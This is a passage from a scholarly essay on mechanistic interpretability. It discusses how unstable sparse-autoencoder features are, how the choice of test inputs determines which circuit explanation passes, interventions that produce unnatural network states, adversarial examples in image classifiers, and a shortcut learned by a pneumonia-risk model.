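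By this measure, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, were less consistent than older types.

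Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with no close counterpart in the second run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes which features it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, so it had been incomplete.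 Others repeated information the smaller dictionary already contained, and they made reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the similar features already there.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain such combinations using coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have one feature for each of three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A larger one might have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so the same square activates only one. Because autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, training favours the combinations in the larger dictionary.

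For an image of one object, you can work out the six features from the nine combinations and vice versa, so the two lists don't contradict each other. This fits the deflationary reading. Features that improve a smaller dictionary are different, because they contain information that it lacks. Adding them fills a gap in one description and doesn't require a choice between rival ones.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

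In a reply titled *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examine the features that don't reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations from different starting weights. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used a different model and a stricter definition of a match.

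Stable features contribute more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and removing them still did much less damage. Unstable features mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings. Training on more text reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8%.

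Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy nearly the same region of activation space in every run. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but divided it up differently in each run, so a given feature from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

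The example partly supports the deflationary reading, because dictionaries that looked different described the same plane. But the artificial data came from 20 particular features that the autoencoders failed to find, so their lists were not all equally correct. The researchers partly recovered the true features by grouping examples in which only one unstable feature was active. In this case, the dictionaries disagreed because the method ignored useful evidence. It is unknown whether a true list also underlies the unstable features in GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature.

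Several methods produce more stable dictionaries. Some tie feature directions to points in the data, impose an order on the features, or train on text the model has written. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates, and initialized new dictionaries with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Older autoencoders with a different activation function already had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

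Stability alone is weak evidence that a list of features is correct, because a method's own constraints can make it return the same features every time. But stability does distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic interpretability scores could remain high.

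Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that a network's internal features are arbitrary, because a reversible transformation can make them unintelligible without changing the network's behaviour. He suggests constraining networks during training to make their internals easier to interpret. But his argument compares different networks with the same behaviour, so it doesn't show that a single trained network has several equally good descriptions.

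### When two explanations are equivalent

To decide whether rival explanations are really the same, we need a definition of equivalence. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks run the same algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm.

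Their test makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task. It then measures how easily a linear map converts one network's activations into another's. If two networks run the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be closer to the second about as often as it is closer to its own original, which gives a score near 1. If variants are always closer to their own originals, the score is 0.

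Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. The test therefore distinguishes algorithms that produce the same answers and gives some indication of how different they are.

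On sentences like the one about John and Mary, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored only 0.13 when compared with each other, while average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier circuit studies and suggests that the two families solve the task differently, so the deflationary reading does not extend to comparisons between models. But Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the published circuits. If a model has several circuits that barely overlap, as Chen and colleagues report for GPT-2, a component outside one circuit may belong to another, and altering it may change the mechanism.

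Sun and Toneva's definition also applies to two explanations of the same network. The OR and AND formulas both fit the hand-built XOR network with three hidden neurons. A second network has only two hidden neurons, which compute the OR formula's variables, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and feed an OR gate. The OR formula fits this network's hidden layer, but the AND formula doesn't, because the AND formula's variables can't be computed from $a_1$ and $a_2$. The formulas are therefore not equivalent under the definition, although both fit the three-neuron network.

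Better circuit searches would not remove this kind of plurality, because the two formulas describe the same neurons and connections. Makou and colleagues tested whether different sets of connections do the same work, and their results support the deflationary reading for copying. They did not test how many algorithms fit a single set of connections, although such multiple fits were the largest source of rival explanations in the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

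## How the test distribution decides which explanation passes

Whether an explanation passes a test depends on which inputs the test uses and how often each kind occurs. Suppose a network receives three bits, A, B and C, and outputs A when C is 0 and B when C is 1. One researcher claims that the network always outputs A, and another claims that it always outputs B. Each claim's score is the share of test inputs on which it matches the network's output.

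"It outputs A" is always right when C is 0. When C is 1, it is right only if A and B happen to be equal. Let $c$ be the share of test inputs with C = 0, and let $r$ be the share with A equal to B, whatever the value of C. The scores are then

$$\text{score}(A) = c + (1-c)\,r, \qquad \text{score}(B) = (1-c) + c\,r.$$

In the first three rows of the table, A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $r$ is one half.

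| Test inputs | "It outputs A" | "It outputs B" | "It outputs A if C is 0, otherwise B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 in 95% of cases | 97.5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| C = 0 in 50% of cases | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| C = 0 in 5% of cases | 52.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| A always equals B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network is the same in every row. With a pass mark of 95%, a researcher who uses the inputs in the first row would accept "it outputs A" and might dismiss the remaining 2.5% as noise. One who uses the inputs in the third row would accept "it outputs B". In the last row, all three claims match the network's output on every input, and testing more inputs of the same kind will never distinguish them.

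An intervention can distinguish them. If the researcher changes A inside the network and leaves B alone, the output changes only when C is 0, but "it outputs A" predicts a change every time. This intervention adds a query to the query distribution $\mu$ that none of the inputs in the last row could provide.

The table also shows how much a good score on one set of inputs guarantees on another. Between the first row and the second, the share of inputs with C = 1 rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%. The error of "it outputs A" also rises tenfold, from 2.5% to 25%. In general, if no question is more than $k$ times as frequent under a new distribution $\mu'$ as under $\mu$, then

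$$L_{\mu'}(e) \le k\,L_{\mu}(e).$$

An explanation with no error under $\mu$ therefore keeps its perfect score however the questions are reweighted. No such $k$ exists for questions that never occur under $\mu$, so the original score guarantees nothing about them.

### Adding and removing questions

Call an explanation exact if it answers every question in the test correctly. An explanation that is exact on a large set of questions is also exact on any part of that set, so removing questions can't make it fail. Removing them can only let in other explanations, namely those whose mistakes were all on the removed questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* writes $Z(\mu)$ for the set of exact explanations. If every question that occurs under $\mu$ also occurs under $\mu'$, then

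$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu).$$

If C is 0 in every test input, "it outputs A" and the full rule both match the network's output exactly. If the researcher adds inputs with C = 1, only the full rule still passes. One such input is enough, because a single mistake excludes an explanation.

Approximate explanations behave differently because they pass or fail on their average score. If the pass mark is 90% and the test contains only inputs with C = 1, the claim "It outputs A" scores 50% and fails. Adding nineteen times as many inputs with C = 0 raises the score to 97.5%, so the claim passes, although it is still wrong about half of the original inputs.

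Adding test inputs can also replace a single best explanation with a tie. Suppose the only admissible explanations are "it outputs A" and "it outputs B". On inputs with C = 0, the first scores 100% and the second 50%. If the researcher adds equally many inputs with C = 1, both score 75%. There were one exact explanation and one best explanation before, and now none is exact and two tie for best. Adding inputs can never enlarge the set of exact explanations, so the set of best explanations can't grow this way if some admissible explanation, such as the full rule, is exact on the wider test.

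Explanations of language models are rarely exact, so a higher score on a wider test is hard to interpret. The explanation may cover the new inputs well, or the new inputs may be easy. Reporting a separate score for each kind of input avoids this problem. The explanation "It outputs A" scores 100% when C is 0 and 50% when C is 1, regardless of how many inputs of each kind the test contains.

A high average score can hide an explanation's failures on rare cases. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 sentences like the one about John and Mary that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2. In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model chose the wrong name in 640 cases, about 1%. The claim "the model always chooses the right name" therefore agrees with the model about 99% of the time, even though it is wrong about every error and doesn't explain how the model finds the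 name. On a test set with equal numbers of sentences the model gets right and wrong, the same claim would score 50%.

### XOR circuits beyond the four ordinary inputs

In the example with A, B and C, we know the rule the network follows. The 2026 blog series "Which Circuit is it?", which includes the post *poking and editing the circuits*, tested whether a wider range of inputs can separate rival circuits in a trained network. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and learned XOR from inputs with random noise added. Several of its circuits gave the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1. The two leading candidates were circuits 34 and 44, numbered according to the neurons they keep.

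The first test added noise to the inputs. Every circuit then disagreed with the full network on some inputs, but circuits 34 and 44 did so to a similar extent. The network outputs a number, and any positive number counts as the answer 1. Circuit 34 matched the network's answers more often than circuit 44, but its outputs near the input (0, 0) seemed to follow the network's less closely. The ranking therefore depended on the error measure as well as the inputs. The second test used distant inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), for which the right answer is still 1. This test didn't produce a clear winner either.

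The experimenters then trained a second network with almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.2). The same tests now separated the circuits, but they gave opposite rankings. Circuit 44 was more reliable than circuit 47 on noisy inputs but less reliable on distant ones. Under some noise, a circuit solved the task better than the full network.

Training without noise constrains a network at only four points. Its answer to an input such as (0.6, 0.3) is largely an accident of training, and a circuit that doesn't reproduce that answer may still correctly describe how the network handles the four points. Noisy training gives the network examples all around each point, so its behaviour there depends more on the task. The series suggests that wider tests are informative only to the extent that the full network performs the task on the wider inputs. It presents this as a pattern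 in a toy setting, and two tiny networks can't support a much broader claim.

Interventions distinguished the circuits better than new inputs did. When the experimenters set neurons shared by the circuit and the network to values from their normal range, circuit 34's output changed slightly more like the network's than circuit 44's did. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post in the series, treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings. It runs the network on two of the four ordinary inputs and combines the circuit's activations from one run with the surroundings' activations from the other.

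Several circuits scored perfectly on whether their own activations could restore or destroy the original answer. Circuit 34 alone had the highest score on whether activations outside the circuit could do so. But the same neurons can be connected in several ways, and the leading variants of circuit 34 all had the same score, including some where neither contained the other. So the swaps favoured one set of neurons but didn't show which connections between them matter. The swaps used only the four inputs on which the circuits had originally tied.

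### Neurons and circuits on unusual inputs

Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, so researchers have to choose a data set. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, in which single neurons seem to encode a simple concept but don't. The sentences that most strongly activated the same neuron suggested different concepts in different data sets.

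In the network with A, B and C, for example, the output neuron looks like a detector of A in a data set where C is always 0, and like a detector of B in one where C is always 1. Both observations are correct, but C doesn't vary within either data set, so you can't tell from either one that the neuron's role depends on C.

Circuits can fail in a similar way. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. The first circuit handles IOI sentences in GPT-2, the second predicts a year later than a given one, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", and the third predicts the name of the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

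They combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 "corrupted" inputs, which gave a million pairs for each circuit. For each pair, they ran the model on the ordinary input but replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted input. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next word, $M(y)$, with those of the circuit, $C(y)$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_y M(y)\,\log\frac{M(y)}{C(y)}.$$

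This is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it grows quickly when the circuit gives a low probability to a word that has a high probability under the model.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but active in romantic ones. The circuit for later years performed best. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer matched the model's. These pairs were its worst because only a few numbers can correctly follow a year such as 1794, while nearly all can follow a corrupted input ending in 01.

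The corrupted input often caused the Python circuit's failures. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even when the ordinary input didn't contain it. The original IOI data paired sentences that differed only in the names, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ. They therefore tested the circuits on a wider $\mu$ than the one used to find them. The failures are still real, but some of them may only show that a circuit doesn't work on inputs it was never claimed to explain.

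Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often large failures occur. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 independent pairs, the value 96% of the way up the sorted list of divergences is at least as high as the true 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. A similar bound for the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence requires about 31,000 pairs. But these guarantees apply only to the distribution from which the pairs were sampled. The IOI data set contained eight different objects, so even a million pairs from it would provide no evidence about a ninth.

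The texts used for ablation matter even if the test inputs stay the same. A mean ablation replaces each activation outside the circuit with its average over a set of texts. If these are IOI sentences, the averages still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Averages over general web text lack this information, so the circuit must also determine that a name comes next. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* concludes that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit, because the ablation method is part of the task. In the post's experiments with a more precise method, the IOI and Python circuits were much less faithful than originally reported.

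### Circuits that change with the prompt

More recent work looks for differences between prompts before averaging over them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every IOI sentence. They start with the attention heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, they list what earlier components contribute to its attention to a particular word, then remove the largest contributions one by one until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, which they call signals, become connections in the circuit. They then repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals.

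The test sentences varied in name order and wording, with 15 templates. In GPT-2, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups according to wording.

One attention head in GPT-2, which copies a name to the output, received very different signals in the two groups. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is named second. Four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head attended to the name because of this mark. When the recipient is named first, the mark would point to the wrong person, and the copying head relied on more general signs of repetition and parallel structure.

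The order of the names may therefore serve as C. The explanation "the model picks the second item in the pair" would do well on a test set where the recipient always comes second, and badly on one with the opposite order. A single circuit for the mixed data set would have to include both sets of signals or leave one out. Leaving one out would lower its score only slightly if the order that set handles is rare.

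This reading needs a further test, because circuits can look different and still function the same way, as Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words. Franco and colleagues compared the signals in the two groups, but they don't report running one group's circuit on the other group's sentences. The descriptions of the signals are also less well supported than the grouping. One language model wrote them and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed the test for having a meaningful description. The circuits also cover only sentences that the model completed correctly, so they can't explain its errors.

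Franco and colleagues also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the sentences in a multilingual model. The circuits again grouped first by the order of the names, then by language within each group. Closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance on the language family tree. The researchers call this result suggestive because four languages form only six pairs. A researcher who tested only English could not tell which signals are specific to English.

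*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuits found by a common search method also vary when researchers change the data or settings slightly. The paper recommends bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many new samples from the existing prompts, repeating the search on each and reporting how much the result varies. This helps catch results that depend on a few prompts, but it can't detect dependence on the data set as a whole, because every new sample comes from the same prompts. If C is always 0 in the original data, it is also 0 in every resample, so the search will find "it outputs A" every time.

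### Features that depend on the training text

A sparse autoencoder depends on both the text used to train it and the text used to interpret its features. Joshi and colleagues point out that its training supports only the claim that a few features at a time reconstruct the activations on the training data well.

To see how the training text can affect the list of features, suppose that a model has one direction $u$ for French text and another direction $v$ for legal text. They are at right angles and both have length 1. If all the French documents in the training text are legal and all the legal documents are French, every such document has the activation $u + v$. An autoencoder can represent this with two features or with a single feature in the combined direction

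$$w = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one feature instead of two, so a preference for sparsity favours it. Now give the autoencoder a French love letter, whose activation is just $u$. If the combined feature detects and writes in the same direction, the reconstruction is

$$(u \cdot w)\,w = \tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}v.$$

The reconstruction is missing half of the French signal and contains a legal signal that isn't in the letter. A researcher who trained the autoencoder on more varied text would probably find two features. The combined feature summarizes the first training text well, and nothing in that text could have shown that the feature combines two directions of the model.

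A dictionary of limited size tends to omit features that are rare in its training text, even if they are common in the text that someone later wants to study. Leaving out a feature that has strength $m$ in a share $f$ of the training text adds about $f m^2$ to the average squared error, so for a given strength, omitting a rarer feature adds less error.

The evidence from trained autoencoders is consistent with this account but does not test it directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that autoencoders often fail to generalize to other settings or tasks. It also cites earlier work in which explanations in terms of human concepts depended strongly on the data set used to define those concepts. But autoencoders may also fail to generalize for other reasons, such as too little training. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to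 train autoencoders on different texts from the same starting weights, then compare the differences between them with the differences between runs on the same text.

### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. The network's response may reveal part of its mechanism, or the intervention may have created new behaviour. *poking and editing the circuits* compared normal and extreme values for neurons inside and outside the XOR network's circuit.

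| Neuron changed | Value in its normal range | Value far outside its range |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Circuit 34 follows the network slightly better than circuit 44 | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Little effect on the network, both circuits pass | All circuits fail |

The extreme values were uninformative inside the circuit, probably because the neurons apply tanh to their sums, and tanh levels off at 1 and −1. It is about 0.96 for a sum of 2 and 0.9999 for a sum of 5. Once the sum is large, the neuron's output is practically the same whatever else the circuit contains, so almost any circuit can predict it.

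Every circuit failed when neurons outside it were set to extreme values. The post takes this as evidence that the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network "leaks", but almost any circuit that leaves out a connected neuron would fail such a test. Suppose the connection from that neuron has a weight of 0.01. A tanh neuron's activation is always between −1 and 1, so in normal operation it can change the next neuron's sum by at most 0.01. If an experimenter sets the activation to 1,000, the sum changes by 10. Leaving out the neuron was justified for normal operation, and the circuit fails only because the experimenter put the neuron in a state it can never reach on its own.

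The post argues that such leaks matter in practice because hardware introduces rounding errors everywhere, including outside the circuit. It cites a finding that a reasoning model's accuracy can vary by up to 9% with the hardware setup. But rounding errors are tiny, and in the post's own experiment, changing values outside the circuit had little effect when they stayed within their normal range. Many small errors across a large model may well add up, but testing one neuron at an impossible value doesn't show whether they do.

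Researchers can't exclude every unnatural state, though, because if two variables always vary together, only a state that never occurs naturally can show which of them the network uses. In the system with two copying nodes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, A and B always have the same value. The experiment that exposed the second pathway set one node to 1 while the other was 0. Each node had a value that it also takes normally, and only the combination was new. This is milder than setting a neuron to 1,000, but it isn't always safe, because new combinations of ordinary values can activate the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

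Researchers can check whether an intervention puts a model in an artificial state by looking for an ordinary input that has the same effect. If the hypothesis about romantic objects is right, activating the dormant parts of GPT-2 would look artificial to anyone whose test sentences contain only drinks and basketballs, but a sentence about a kiss would show that the model reaches this state without intervention. Failing to find such an input is weaker evidence that the state is artificial, because the input may simply be rare.

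Smaller interventions are another safeguard, because their effects are less likely to come from pushing the model into an unfamiliar state. When Franco and colleagues removed signals from GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the activations kept almost the same length and direction, with a cosine similarity close to 0.99, yet performance on the IOI task still often changed. Small interventions aren't proof either, though, because even a small change can activate a dormant pathway if it points in the right direction.

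Sometimes people want to explain how a network behaves in unnatural states. Developers can steer a language model by adding a value to its activations, for instance to make it act as if it were the Golden Gate Bridge. An explanation meant to help them has to predict what the model does in states that no prompt would produce, so $\mu$ should include those states. It should exclude them if the explanation is only about how a network computes XOR for four inputs.

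An explanation that is adequate for steering a model on one set of prompts may fail on another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing certain activations makes it refuse more often, this supports a claim about the prompts and interventions in the experiment. It does not show that these activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

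## Which features are the ones to explain

An explanation that is simpler than a network leaves something out, and the cost of each omission depends on the test inputs. This leads to an argument that the network alone doesn't determine which of its features need explaining:

1. A usable explanation of a large network leaves out some of its behaviour or gets it wrong.
2. Whether an omission is acceptable depends on how much weight the test gives to the inputs it affects.
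3. Nothing in the network fixes these weights.
4. Which features need explaining therefore depends partly on judgments that nobody can read off the network.

The argument does not apply to some small networks, because they have an explanation that is both simple and exact. The rule "A if C is 0, otherwise B", for example, passes however we weight the inputs. Nobody has found such a rule for a language model, though nothing in principle rules one out. Judging an explanation by its largest error instead of its average error would also make the weights irrelevant, but researchers would still have to decide which inputs to allow and how large an error to tolerate.

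The weight of an input combines a fact with an evaluation. Let $p(x)$ be how often the input $x$ will occur, and $v(x)$ how much it matters that the explanation is right about $x$. The weight of $x$ in the test is then

$$\mu(x) = \frac{p(x)\,v(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,v(x')}.$$

The frequencies $p$ are facts, though often uncertain ones, while the importance $v$ depends on what people want from the network. The test score depends only on their product. Someone who thinks a kind of input is common but harmless may therefore choose the same test as someone who thinks it is rare but dangerous. Researchers who choose different tests may disagree about facts, values or both.

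### Image patterns that people can't see

Image classifiers are a good test of the argument because they respond to patterns that most people would call irrelevant. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a change that people can't see made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. If such errors are random quirks, an explanation of how the network recognizes pandas can ignore them.

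Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes exploit patterns that really do help to classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

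$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

A pattern can be both reliable and invisible. Suppose that in pictures of dogs, a fixed, scattered half of the 10,000 pixels are brighter by 0.1 and the other half are darker by 0.1, while in pictures of cats the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling the animals apart. But if we reverse the sign of the second half and average all the pixels, the random variation shrinks to 0.01, and the average identifies the animal almost every time. An attacker can reverse the sign of the average by shifting every pixel by 0.2,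 only a fifth of its standard deviation.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They chose a new class for each image in a training set. They then changed the image slightly, so that an ordinary trained network assigned it to the new class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and measured its accuracy on unaltered images with correct labels.

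| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The networks trained with a fixed rule for assigning labels score lowest but provide the best evidence. Under such a rule, every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on what people can see would then call ordinary dogs cats, so the correct answers must come from something else. In the random version, visible features are nearly useless for predicting the new label. The altered images may still contain a little visible information about it, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh which found that this explains only a small part of the accuracy.

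On ordinary photographs, visible and invisible patterns usually favour the same class, so the explanation "it recognizes ears and tails" may match the network's answers about as well as one that also includes the invisible patterns. A researcher who tests only ordinary photographs could leave those patterns out of the explanation, but one who expects attacks could not. Either researcher would be wrong to claim that the network doesn't use them, because changing them changes its answers.

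Even the label "non-robust" depends on a human choice about which changes to an input count as small. Kamberov (2025) points out in *Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability* that research on adversarial examples assumes a distance between inputs, and that a misclassified input counts as adversarial only if it is close to a correctly classified one. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of data points, where a classifier is vulnerable to the extent that the attacker's measure of distance differs from the one that fits the data. With another measure, the same network could have different non-robust features.

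### Signal, noise or artefact

Not every adversarial example exploits useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that don't fool other networks and can't teach a new network to classify ordinary images. Eric Wallace objected that the network that supplied the new labels had learned from correct ones, so the second network may simply have picked up what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the second network could only have learned it through non-robust features. The reply is convincing at least for the fixed-rule version, where the visible content suggests the wrong class.

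Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* that the choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the *artefact*. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This Doppler effect misleads listeners who think the horn itself has changed, but anyone who understands it can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed.

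Buckner also discusses Fourier series, which approximate a signal by adding up waves. Where the signal jumps, the approximation overshoots by about 9% of the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. A doctor reading the heart rate from an electrocardiogram may find the overshoot useful because it marks the jumps, but one who uses the same data to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake. There is one factual answer to what causes the overshoot, but whether it is an error depends on the purpose.

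Buckner recommends analysing the same data with many different methods to find out whether a pattern is an artefact, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Ilyas and colleagues similarly trained five network designs on images altered to fool a sixth network. Adversarial examples made for the sixth network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. The patterns are therefore not peculiar to one design, although networks that learn in similar ways may share artefacts.

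Buckner connects the problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. Quine replied that evolution has shaped us to notice features that helped our ancestors survive, though he expected mature sciences to replace some of them. Networks don't share that history, so a pattern that seems unnatural to us may still be a good basis for prediction. Many birds see colours that people can't, and those colours are no less real. But an explanation that relies on a pattern nobody can grasp may not help anyone understand the network.

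Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose an origin for the patterns that would make many of them artefacts. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions of different features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If an attacker raises feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ and its overlap with a target feature is $\epsilon_i$, the target rises by

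$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

If 400 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target, raising each by only 0.05 raises the target by 2.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then restore them. Sparser features led to more superposition and generally to greater vulnerability to adversarial attacks, except in one arrangement of them. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced both. The evidence from a larger image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer, images altered by a strong attack activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images. But a weaker attack hardly increased the number, and nobody can yet directly vary the superposition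 in such a network. Gorton and Lewis therefore don't claim that superposition is the only cause of the vulnerability.

They also suggest, but didn't test, that Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from mislabelled images because the alterations to those images contain mixtures of useful features. If they are right, someone who wants to know what the network has learned about pandas could treat the interference as a side effect, but someone who wants to defend the network against attacks would have to explain it.

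### A shortcut in hospital records

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that people can often see easily, but that predicts the label for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) describes a model that sorted pneumonia patients by their risk of death. It was an excellent predictor, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk, and doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had been sent straight to intensive care, and the extra attention had lowered their death rate.

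Suppose that 5% of the patients have asthma, and that an explanation of the model leaves asthma out. It disagrees with the model about 40% of these patients and agrees about everyone else. Its score is then 98%, and a hospital with a pass mark of 95% would accept it. Now suppose the hospital decides that each patient with asthma should count 19 times as much as any other patient. Patients with asthma then have half of the total weight, so the score falls to

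$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 80\%.$$

A clinic where half of the patients have asthma would get the same score without making any such decision. It would reject the explanation because of a fact about its patients, whereas the hospital rejects it because of a value judgment.

Doctors could recognize the problem because they knew about asthma, and they could not have found it from the model alone. The example also shows why Watson asks what an explanation should be faithful to. The model does predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, and a hospital that wants to know how the model works needs to know this. But asthma does not make pneumonia less dangerous, so a hospital that wants to learn about pneumonia would be misled if it took the model's rule as a medical discovery.

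### Four candidates for a neutral distribution

If one distribution of inputs were uniquely right, researchers wouldn't need to choose how to weight the inputs. The training data are an obvious candidate, because the network learned its weights from them. They suit questions about what a network has learned. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) describe experiments in particle physics in which adding certain physical quantities to the training data hardly improved a network, while removing all information about them ruined its performance. The network must have learned to compute these quantities from the other data.

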